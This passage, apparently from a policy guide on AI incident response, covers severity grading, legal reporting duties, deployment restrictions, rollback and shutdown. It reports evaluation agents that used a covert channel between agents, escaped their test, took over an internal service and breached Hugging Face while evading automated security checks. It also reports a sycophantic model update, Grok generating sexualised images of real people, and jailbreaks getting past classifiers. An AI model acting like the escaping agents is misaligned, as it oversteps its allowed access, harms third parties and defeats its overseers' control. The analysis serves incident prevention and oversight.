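| Level | Worst harm, done or still possible | Who may declare it | Who may lower the level or close the incident |
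|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuisance, such as offensive output or a short outage | Any employee | The team that owns the model |
| 2 | A loss that the provider or customer can repair | Any employee | The on-call responder |
| 3 | Serious injury, a loss that nobody can repair, or a model acting outside the systems it may use | The on-call responder, alone | An incident lead from outside the affected team |
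| 4 | A death, or a realistic route to many deaths or to damage across many organisations | The on-call responder, alone | The incident lead and a senior executive together |

Possible harm counts as much as actual harm because the provider can still prevent it. Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the damage can be reversed, so an agent that corrupts a database has done level 2 damage if there is a good backup and level 3 damage otherwise. An unexplained cause raises the level because staff cannot be sure that the incident has stopped.

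One person can raise the severity level, because the on-call responder should not need a manager's permission to do so at night. Lowering it from level 3 or 4 requires someone with no stake in the interrupted work, because the team running an evaluation usually has a deadline and is most likely to find an innocent explanation convincing.

The costs favour pausing early. Suppose that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 and that letting a genuine breakout continue costs $20 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 50,000 / 20,000,000, or 0.25%. An engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless should still pause.

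By the same figures, if a monitor produces 10,000 alerts and only one is genuine, pausing for every alert would cost $500 million to prevent $20 million of damage. So the provider first has to filter its alerts, as it does with a classifier's flags, until more than one in 400 of those that reach the responder is genuine.

SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice are both relevant to who declares an incident and who grades it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, which helps when a manager has graded an event too low. Under the EU Code of Practice, providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility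 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that people with these responsibilities need adequate resources, including access to information. A provider could let its monitoring staff declare an incident and require its assurance staff to agree before anyone lowers the grade.

Whoever changes an incident's severity grade should record the time, the evidence and the reason. Grades will change as more facts become known, and a regulator may later ask when the provider knew enough to report.

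### Three events graded

Three invented events lead to very different answers about whether an incident has happened and how serious it is. In the first, a health chatbot gives a dangerously high dose for a heart medicine. Over nine days, 40,000 people see the answer; twelve go to hospital and nobody dies. In the second, an insurer's agent deletes 80,000 old claims files that it was supposed to archive, and staff restore them all from a backup. In the third, an intruder copies the weights of a provider's most capable model, and nobody has yet seen the copy in use.

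| Measure | Dangerous medical advice | Deleted records | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity scale | Level 4 while the answer is still reaching users, then level 3 | Level 3 until staff know the cause, then level 2 | Level 4 |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes | Probably not | Probably not, on the Act's wording |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | No | No | Not until someone dies or is injured |
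| Covered incident (H.R. 9917) | No | Only if the agent pursued an unintended goal | No |
| OECD | Serious incident | Incident | Hazard |

Twelve people needed hospital treatment, so the chatbot incident meets the EU definition if the advice made them ill. It would not meet California's definition even if 60 people had died, because bad advice is not help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control. Under H.R. 9917, it would become a covered incident at the tenth death. The provider lowers the incident's grade from 4 to 3 once staff have corrected the answer and found out why the model gave it. Staff would still need to reach the people who had already read the wrong answer, and perhaps only the chatbot's operator can do that.

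The Commission's draft would treat the loss of the deleted files as irreversible if they were essential records, such as patient data, that nobody could reliably reconstruct. The same deletion could therefore be a serious incident at a hospital without a backup but not at the insurer with one. Under H.R. 9917, the classification depends more on the agent's behaviour than on the loss. An agent that misunderstood "archive" was still trying to do what its operator wanted. The case for calling the deletion a loss of control is much stronger if the agent had orders never to delete anything and did so to free up space for another task.

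The theft of the weights gets the highest grade on the scale but probably meets none of the three legal definitions. Nobody has suffered harm, but the thief can remove the model's safeguards, copy the file and give it to others, and the provider cannot get it back. If the model could help someone attack many organisations, a warning would be useful only before the first attack. The theft of a much weaker model would be level 3, because the loss is permanent but the likely damage is smaller. H.R. 9917 would cover a model that obtained its own weights without authorisation, but it does not cover a human who steals them.

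### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some of their safeguards removed. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of a model OpenAI offered to customers. The other, which was mainly responsible, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

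OpenAI had its first warning almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel, and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation and also found the message channel. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

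Late on 4 July an internal software service failed, and the next day another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. This time OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and on 6 July they notified the software's maker. The leaders of the response did not know about the message channel, although the May team and the June responders had both seen it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

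The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model powered the agents. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

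OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and staff began to stop the evaluation. They saw no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more saved version.

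The late May observations were already level 3 on the severity scale because agents were acting outside the systems they were allowed to use. The responders on 27 June seem to have considered the alert explained once they knew which test the traffic came from. The mistake was understandable, because a test of hacking ability will produce traffic that looks like hacking, but knowing the source did not tell them whether the agents were staying within the test.

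The declaration on 5 July had a different weakness. OpenAI treated the event as a compromised server and repaired the server. When the evaluations restarted two days later, it still had not explained why the agents had attacked the server. A rule requiring staff to explain the cause before lowering the grade would have kept the evaluations paused, if the incident lead took "cause" to include the agents' behaviour as well as the flaw they exploited.

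Hugging Face's announcement, which described a swarm of autonomous agents, gave OpenAI another chance to check whether the agents were its own. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had opened an incident about agents that took over one of its services. Whenever another company reports an attack by unidentified agents, a provider that runs such tests could routinely check whether they might be its own.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them. Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents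 hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their review did not cover the observations in May, the decision of 27 June or the response on 5 July.

The company has since changed who decides and what happens when nobody is sure. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work involved unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule would have required staff to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, but only if the monitoring system had rated the alert as severe.

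OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. The list would cover what the internal team saw in May. The new protocol will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it based that estimate on tests it ran after the event, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

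### Whether EU duties reached the unreleased model

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* sets out the argument that Europe's reporting rules did not cover the prototype model mainly responsible for the breach. Under Article 55, a company's duty to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, begins when it places a model on the market. OpenAI never placed the prototype on the market, so on this reading it did not have to tell the AI Office what the model did.

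GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the argument because OpenAI already had it on the market, and in the tests its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. A provider should not be able to escape a duty by switching off a released model's safeguards in the laboratory, though OpenAI could argue that the tested version lacked the safeguards of the commercial one. Even so, a report limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out most of the intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The clearest example would be an incident caused entirely by unreleased models.

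What happened at Hugging Face may also fall short of the harm threshold. Nobody died, and the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it did have to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. It is doubtful that this counts as "serious harm to property" if the Commission applies the test in its draft guidance, since Hugging Face could restore the machines to use.

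OpenAI's filings do not clarify where the threshold lies. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about a German website that thousands of its agents allegedly took over in May. Hennis doubts that this event, on a dormant wiki, met the legal test, and notes that the Commission has not named the provision under which OpenAI reported it. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report for a different security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

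Reporting in doubtful cases invites questions and publicity. The Code of Practice reduces this drawback a little by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission's reporting template takes the same position, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The AI Office has begun to test how far its powers go. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests do not settle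 that question, and the Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

California's SB 53 handles unreleased models more directly. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well qualify. Nobody was injured, so the only incident category that could fit is deceiving the developer. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, which might amount to deception. SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption may not apply. The hardest element to prove would be a materially increased catastrophic risk, although OpenAI itself has called the incident a "warning shot" about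 loss of control.

H.R. 9917 would exclude anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. The agents began in a structured test and ended in another company's live systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exclusion should end when a model leaves that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the whole episode was part of the test.

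## Restricting a model without shutting it down

Once staff have declared an incident, they have to contain it, which means stopping it from continuing or spreading. Shutting the model down would often do this, but it would also cut off every insurer that relies on the claims assistant. Many incidents involve one ability, one group of users or one faulty update, so the provider can restrict just that and keep the rest of the service running.

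### The 2023 list of deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a graded response to incidents with deployed models. A deployment correction is a change to a model's availability or abilities after release. The corrections fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its abilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A provider can combine them, for example by letting only outside auditors retrain a model for a special task.

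Most of the measures already existed. The paper drew on a list of safety controls compiled by other researchers, and it noted that OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an inaccurate tool for spotting AI-written text. Its main contribution was its advice on preparing to use such measures. A provider should decide in advance which events trigger each restriction, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. Customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services, can go on an allowlist so that they keep access when others lose it.

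*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, repeated the five kinds of measure and added that they depend on continuous logging. In recent policy work, Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident, and H.R. 9917 also has a graded framework. The bill's drafters didn't necessarily borrow from the paper, since other industries have long graded their emergency measures.

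O'Brien and colleagues imagined moving whole groups of users to an older model during an emergency. Providers now do this one request at a time, as a routine safeguard. None of these restrictions work on models whose weights can be downloaded, as the paper acknowledges.

### Rate and compute limits

The mildest measure is a cap on how much anyone can use the model. The gateway already counts each account's requests, so a lower cap can take effect within minutes. A provider can also limit how long an agent can work on one task, how much text the model can process at once, or how many applications may use it.

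These limits work best against harms that grow with volume, such as spam. They can also remove an ability that depends on volume. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical where they used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Some of the agents then join a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on a prepared allowlist.

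The strength of a per-account usage cap depends on how easily an attacker can get more accounts. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who can make up to 10,000 attempts a day would average up to 10 successes a day.

| Daily cap per account | Attacker's accounts | Attempts per day | Expected successes per day | Chance of at least one success that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
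| None | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 attempts | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 100 attempts | 50 | 5,000 | 5 | About 99% |
| 100 attempts | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

An attacker with 50 accounts recovers half of what the cap took away, and the cap has no effect on an attacker with 100. The strength of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the identity check stops one person from opening many accounts.

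Even an attacker with a single account has a 95% chance of at least one success within 30 days. The cap delays the attacker, which helps only if the provider uses that time to find them. If the provider bans each account after 20 attempts, the attacker needs an average of 50 accounts for each success. A success then costs $50 if each account costs $1, but $10,000 if each account needs a borrowed or stolen identity document that costs $200.

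These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. This is no longer true once the attacker finds a reusable jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around the safeguards, because the next hundred attempts may all succeed. For some harms, such as a workable weapon design, one success is enough, so the provider should look at the last column of the table rather than the expected number.

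Caps mainly inconvenience heavy users. A limit of 100 requests a day would stop the claims assistant early in the morning, but exempting large customers would give attackers a reason to hide among their users. OpenAI deals with this by making the scope of a restriction depend on whether the customer distinguishes between its users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation's access to the models concerned when suspicious hacking activity passes a threshold. If the organisation sends a separate code for each user, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

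### Instructions, filters and tools

If the problem is what the model does rather than how much it does, the quickest remedy is often to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation. This requires no retraining and can reach all users of the provider's own app within hours. But the model may follow the new instructions inconsistently, and a determined user may get it to ignore them. API customers often write their own system prompts, so the provider's change may never reach their products, such as a claims assistant.

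A filter is harder to bypass with clever prompts than the model's own safeguards because it runs outside the model. Developers can adjust an existing filter quickly, but training a new one takes longer. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, a classifier that the company trained over about the next two weeks. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

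Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifiers will then usually reach only this band, while more dangerous material stays blocked. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers blocked more innocent questions from developers.

Retraining the model to refuse is slower than adding a filter and may be less effective than it appears. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them, so a new jailbreak may still elicit them.

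For agents, the simplest restriction may be to take away a tool. If the insurer's agent deletes files it should have archived, withdrawing its permission to delete stops the damage at once, and the agent can still read and summarise. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users set a list of permitted or forbidden websites for each project (OpenAI).

The provider often can't withdraw the tool itself. To delete a file, for example, a model normally produces a request, and the customer's program carries it out. The provider can block such requests in the model's output, but the customer has the surest control. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action before carrying it out, and to refuse all such actions if the checking system is unavailable.

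Taking away a tool doesn't work if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent with no browser may still reach the internet by running code. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of an environment meant to contain them.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A provider can pass a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

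In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broader restriction. Requests that its classifiers associate with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor) go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it notified users each time. The effect varied widely between customers because most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model. A drug company would have lost Fable 5 for much of its work, while an insurer might have seen no effect.

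Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the handover for API customers. When a classifier declines a request, the customer receives a refusal labelled with a reason, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer has switched on automatic fallback, Anthropic runs the same request on a weaker model and returns an answer that names the model that wrote it. For about an hour afterwards, messages in that conversation may go straight to the weaker model.

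The refusal and the fallback to a weaker model can each break a product. The refusal arrives as a normal response rather than an error, so a program that checks only for errors might treat an empty answer as a real one. If the weaker model is overloaded, Anthropic does not attempt the fallback and the customer gets the refusal. A software company therefore needs to keep spare capacity on a model it may rarely use and test its product on both models.

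Safeguards can make a model less useful to honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, compares Anthropic's own test results for Fable 5.1 with those for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

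Rerouting also leaves the attacker with a working model. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on the system, every successful break ran on the fallback model. Anthropic gives the weaker model its own safety systems, but a provider that relies on rerouting alone only moves the weak point to the fallback model. The provider needs to assess what harm an attacker could do with that model, particularly if it was the company's best a few months earlier.

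Providers can narrow the classifiers as they learn from mistakes. Claude Opus 5 reroutes cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its classifier system has two stages, like the one in the base-rate example. A quick check of the model's internal activity covers every request, and a second model evaluates only the requests that the first check flags.

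### Reserving an ability for verified users

Rerouting treats a hospital's security team and a criminal alike if they send the same request, as they often do in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or planning to attack it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI therefore began a pilot that let people verify their identity, or companies apply on behalf of their staff, to use its models for higher-risk security work.

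OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex from its release because it judged the model more capable than earlier ones, not because of any publicly known attack. The restriction caused problems for some customers in the first weeks. OpenAI at first applied the checks to whole accounts, so a developer could lose access to the better model even for unrelated work. It acknowledged that it might flag legitimate activity and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

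Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from limiting what models do to verifying who uses them. The company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer requests, to vetted users. By late November the scheme, now called Daybreak, had three levels of access (OpenAI).

| Level | Who can have it | What changes |
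|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but normally not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the most capable general models, and access to some specialised cybersecurity models |

After approval, an administrator must still enable access for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app the user must also switch it on. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, needs a further approval and accepts requests only from listed network addresses. Paying more does not guarantee access. Approved companies may not extend access to their own customers, because OpenAI would not have vetted those customers.

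Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs.

Verified access stops casual misuse, but it burdens legitimate researchers who have no employer to vouch for them or who don't want to hand over identity documents. It also makes every approved account worth stealing. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members using its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on phishing-resistant account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems had similar protection.

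Verified access can be introduced quickly in an emergency only if the list of approved users already exists. Even then, it may be too risky. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping its model available to allowlisted customers during an attack but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

### Regional limits and the Grok case

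A provider can withdraw a model, or one of its functions, from a country within hours by refusing connections from network addresses there. This suits a legal problem confined to that country. It inconveniences everyone there, including people who did nothing wrong, and anyone with a virtual private network can get around it by appearing to be elsewhere.

To enforce a limit, the provider must also know the fact it depends on. On 12 June 2026, after the Amazon finding, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. An internet address shows only a user's rough location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

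xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried several measures in quick succession in January 2026. Users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

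The company first limited image generation to paying subscribers, a step reported on 9 January. People with a credit card on file are easier to identify, but the measure did not restrict what they could make. TechSpot, a technology news site, pointed out that anyone could still create such images for free in the separate Grok app. Lawmakers and victims called the change insulting and ineffective.

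On 14 January X's safety team announced two further measures. For all users, including paying subscribers, it had blocked the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. It had also stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (DW). The next day The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working.

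Jokes about the practice were circulating on X by 4 January at the latest, so the first restriction came at least five days after the practice began, and the second at least ten. At 1,000 images an hour, the low end of "thousands", the five days between the two announcements would have added 120,000 images if the paywall had no effect. The paywall probably had some effect on X itself, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

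xAI's main mistake was the order of its measures. It could have switched off the editing of photographs of people for everyone until it had a working filter. Users who wanted to brighten a holiday picture would have lost the feature for a week or two. The geographical block was also a poor fit for the harm, because it depends on where the user is. It does not protect a woman in a country that bans such images if the person editing her photograph is in another country.

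### Rollback and the GPT-4o update

A rollback replaces the deployed version of a model with an earlier one. It can remove a fault introduced by an update even before anyone has found the cause, which makes it attractive when time is short. But it affects everyone who uses the model, and they lose the update's improvements along with its faults.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

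- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI started to release the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** They started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI restored the older version for free users first and for paying users later on 29 April. The new instructions came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five. Using both was sensible because the new instructions, though only a partial fix, worked quickly and limited the damage during the day that the rollback needed.

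According to OpenAI, one of the update's changes was to reward the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. In tests with a small share of users, people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In one example, O'Brien and colleagues propose restricting a model automatically when users mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. Such a trigger would probably have missed this fault, because users may well rate a flattering model higher than an honest one.

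A rollback fails if the earlier version has the same fault, which is why the 2023 paper allows for withdrawing several versions at once. Rolling back can also restore weaknesses that the update had repaired. It is possible only if the provider has kept the older version ready to run, with enough computers to serve everyone. Instructions that API customers have adjusted to the new model may also work badly on the old one.

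### Restricting a model without telling anyone

These measures become more controversial when customers don't know about them. In Fable 5's first days, Anthropic secretly weakened some of its answers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. When the system detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 would give a less useful answer without the user knowing.

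Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For a provider with 100 million requests a day, that would mean 30,000 weakened answers daily. Some would go to people the classifier had misjudged, who would have no reason to appeal. A programmer who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may build on it or spend days looking for a fault in their own work.

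Researchers who usually disagree with each other objected to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling that his access could be withdrawn covertly, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball described the policy as "secret sabotage". Ball also thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A provider can't easily answer this criticism when the hidden restriction also handicaps its competitors.

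Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days of the launch and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation, which contains the best argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it passes, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers, so openness may inconvenience honest customers.

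OpenAI had a similar problem in February, although it seems to have resulted from haste. When it began rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, only a test version of one Codex program notified users of the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a paying user said they noticed the model had become slower and different, then found GPT-5.2 named in the logs. This is only one user's account, but it suggests that secrecy works poorly against the people it is meant to fool. Someone who can plan a cyberattack can probably also spot a weaker model, while less technical customers remain unaware.

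The case for delaying notice to a particular suspect is sounder. O'Brien and colleagues observe that security teams sometimes let an intruder continue, unaware of being noticed, so that the team can learn who the intruder is and how to keep them out. This supports watching an account closely, which a provider can do without secretly giving anyone a worse product. It also applies only when the provider is confident that it can step in before the intruder does serious harm.

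A reasonable rule would have providers tell customers whenever a restriction changes an answer, and identify the restriction's broad category and the model that replied, but not reveal the exact wording or score that triggered it. Anthropic's current interface does roughly this. To make probing more expensive, the company also charges for some requests refused before the model produces any output, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests refused at that stage, presumably because innocent developers send many of them.

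A provider that delays notice for an investigation can limit the damage by requiring a senior person to approve the delay, recording the reason and setting an end date.

### Choosing a measure

Staff can use the severity grade to judge how urgently to act, but to decide what to do they need to know how the harm happens. The three invented events from the severity scale need quite different restrictions.

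| Event | First restriction | What stays in service | What the restriction cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a heart medicine | Filter on answers about doses of that medicine; rollback if a recent update caused the error | Other health questions | The 40,000 people who have already seen the answer |
| Insurer's agent deletes records | Withdrawal of the permission to delete | Reading and summarising files | The files already gone |
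| Intruder steals a model's weights | None that reaches the stolen copy | The provider's own service | Anything the thief does |

When several measures would stop the harm, the provider should generally choose the one that affects the fewest innocent people. A broader measure is better if the narrow one would take too long. For example, if a filter needs two weeks of training and the harm doubles every day, the provider might switch off the whole function until the filter is ready. Starting broad and then narrowing is also safer when nobody yet understands the cause.

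A provider should let the system restrict a model without human approval when people would be too slow to intervene, such as when the model is about to output instructions for making a pathogen. Automatic restrictions should be easy to reverse because the trigger will sometimes be wrong. Decisions that affect thousands of businesses usually justify a few minutes of human thought, provided that someone with the authority to act is available.

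In June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to score the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. On that evidence, it was proportionate to improve the filter but not to cut off every user.

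Customers will object less to a restriction they agreed to beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers write deployment corrections into their contracts and exempt them from uptime guarantees. Otherwise a provider might restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying compensation. They also suggest that the provider and its safety-critical customers agree in advance on a substitute, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. The provider would contact those customers first and could reach the others by email or a public notice.

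After restricting a model, staff should test it on every platform where it runs by repeating the request or action that caused the incident. xAI's paywall would have failed this test because the standalone app still produced the images.

### Lifting a restriction

Restrictions can last too long as well as end too soon, because staff who lift one wrongly will be blamed, while nobody may notice the customers who left over false alarms. An expiry date helps because someone then has to justify an extension. OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious hacking activity appear to last seven days unless the customer wins an appeal sooner. But automatic expiry suits a suspicious account much better than a fault in the model, because the fault will still be there when the restriction ends.

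Before lifting a restriction on a faulty model, the provider should be able to explain the cause and show that the repair works against variations of the original problem. If an attack still succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The provider would need about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks to be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000. Those tests also have to resemble what real attackers would try, since repeating the old prompt 3,000 times would show only that the old prompt no longer works.

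The provider should also test a classifier on harmless requests. If it stops every attack by blocking half of all programming questions, customers will look for ways around it or move to a less careful company.

O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally including tests by outsiders. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Access then returned in stages. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to cloud hosts as quickly as possible. On Anthropic's services, many subscribers could temporarily use only part of their weekly allowance on it.

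Restoring access in stages limits how many people a mistake affects, but each stage has to last long enough to reveal the mistake. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and users with restored access have 10,000 conversations a day, the first case will take ten days to appear on average. Someone outside the team that made the repair should decide when to move to the next stage, for the same reason that an outsider has to approve lowering a severity grade.

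## Shutting a model down

A provider has to stop a model completely when no restriction is both narrow enough to be safe and quick enough to help. This can happen when staff do not know which ability is causing the harm, or when the model is acting on its own and getting around each new limit.

Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible. A widely deployed model falls between these extremes because it runs in many buildings that belong to several companies, and no single person can unplug them all.

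### Levels of intervention

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort the possible switches by level, from the hardware to the software that lets a model act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", someone with the technical control to carry out an order. The table applies this scheme to the usual ways of deploying a model.

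| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Whoever operates the building, often a cloud host |
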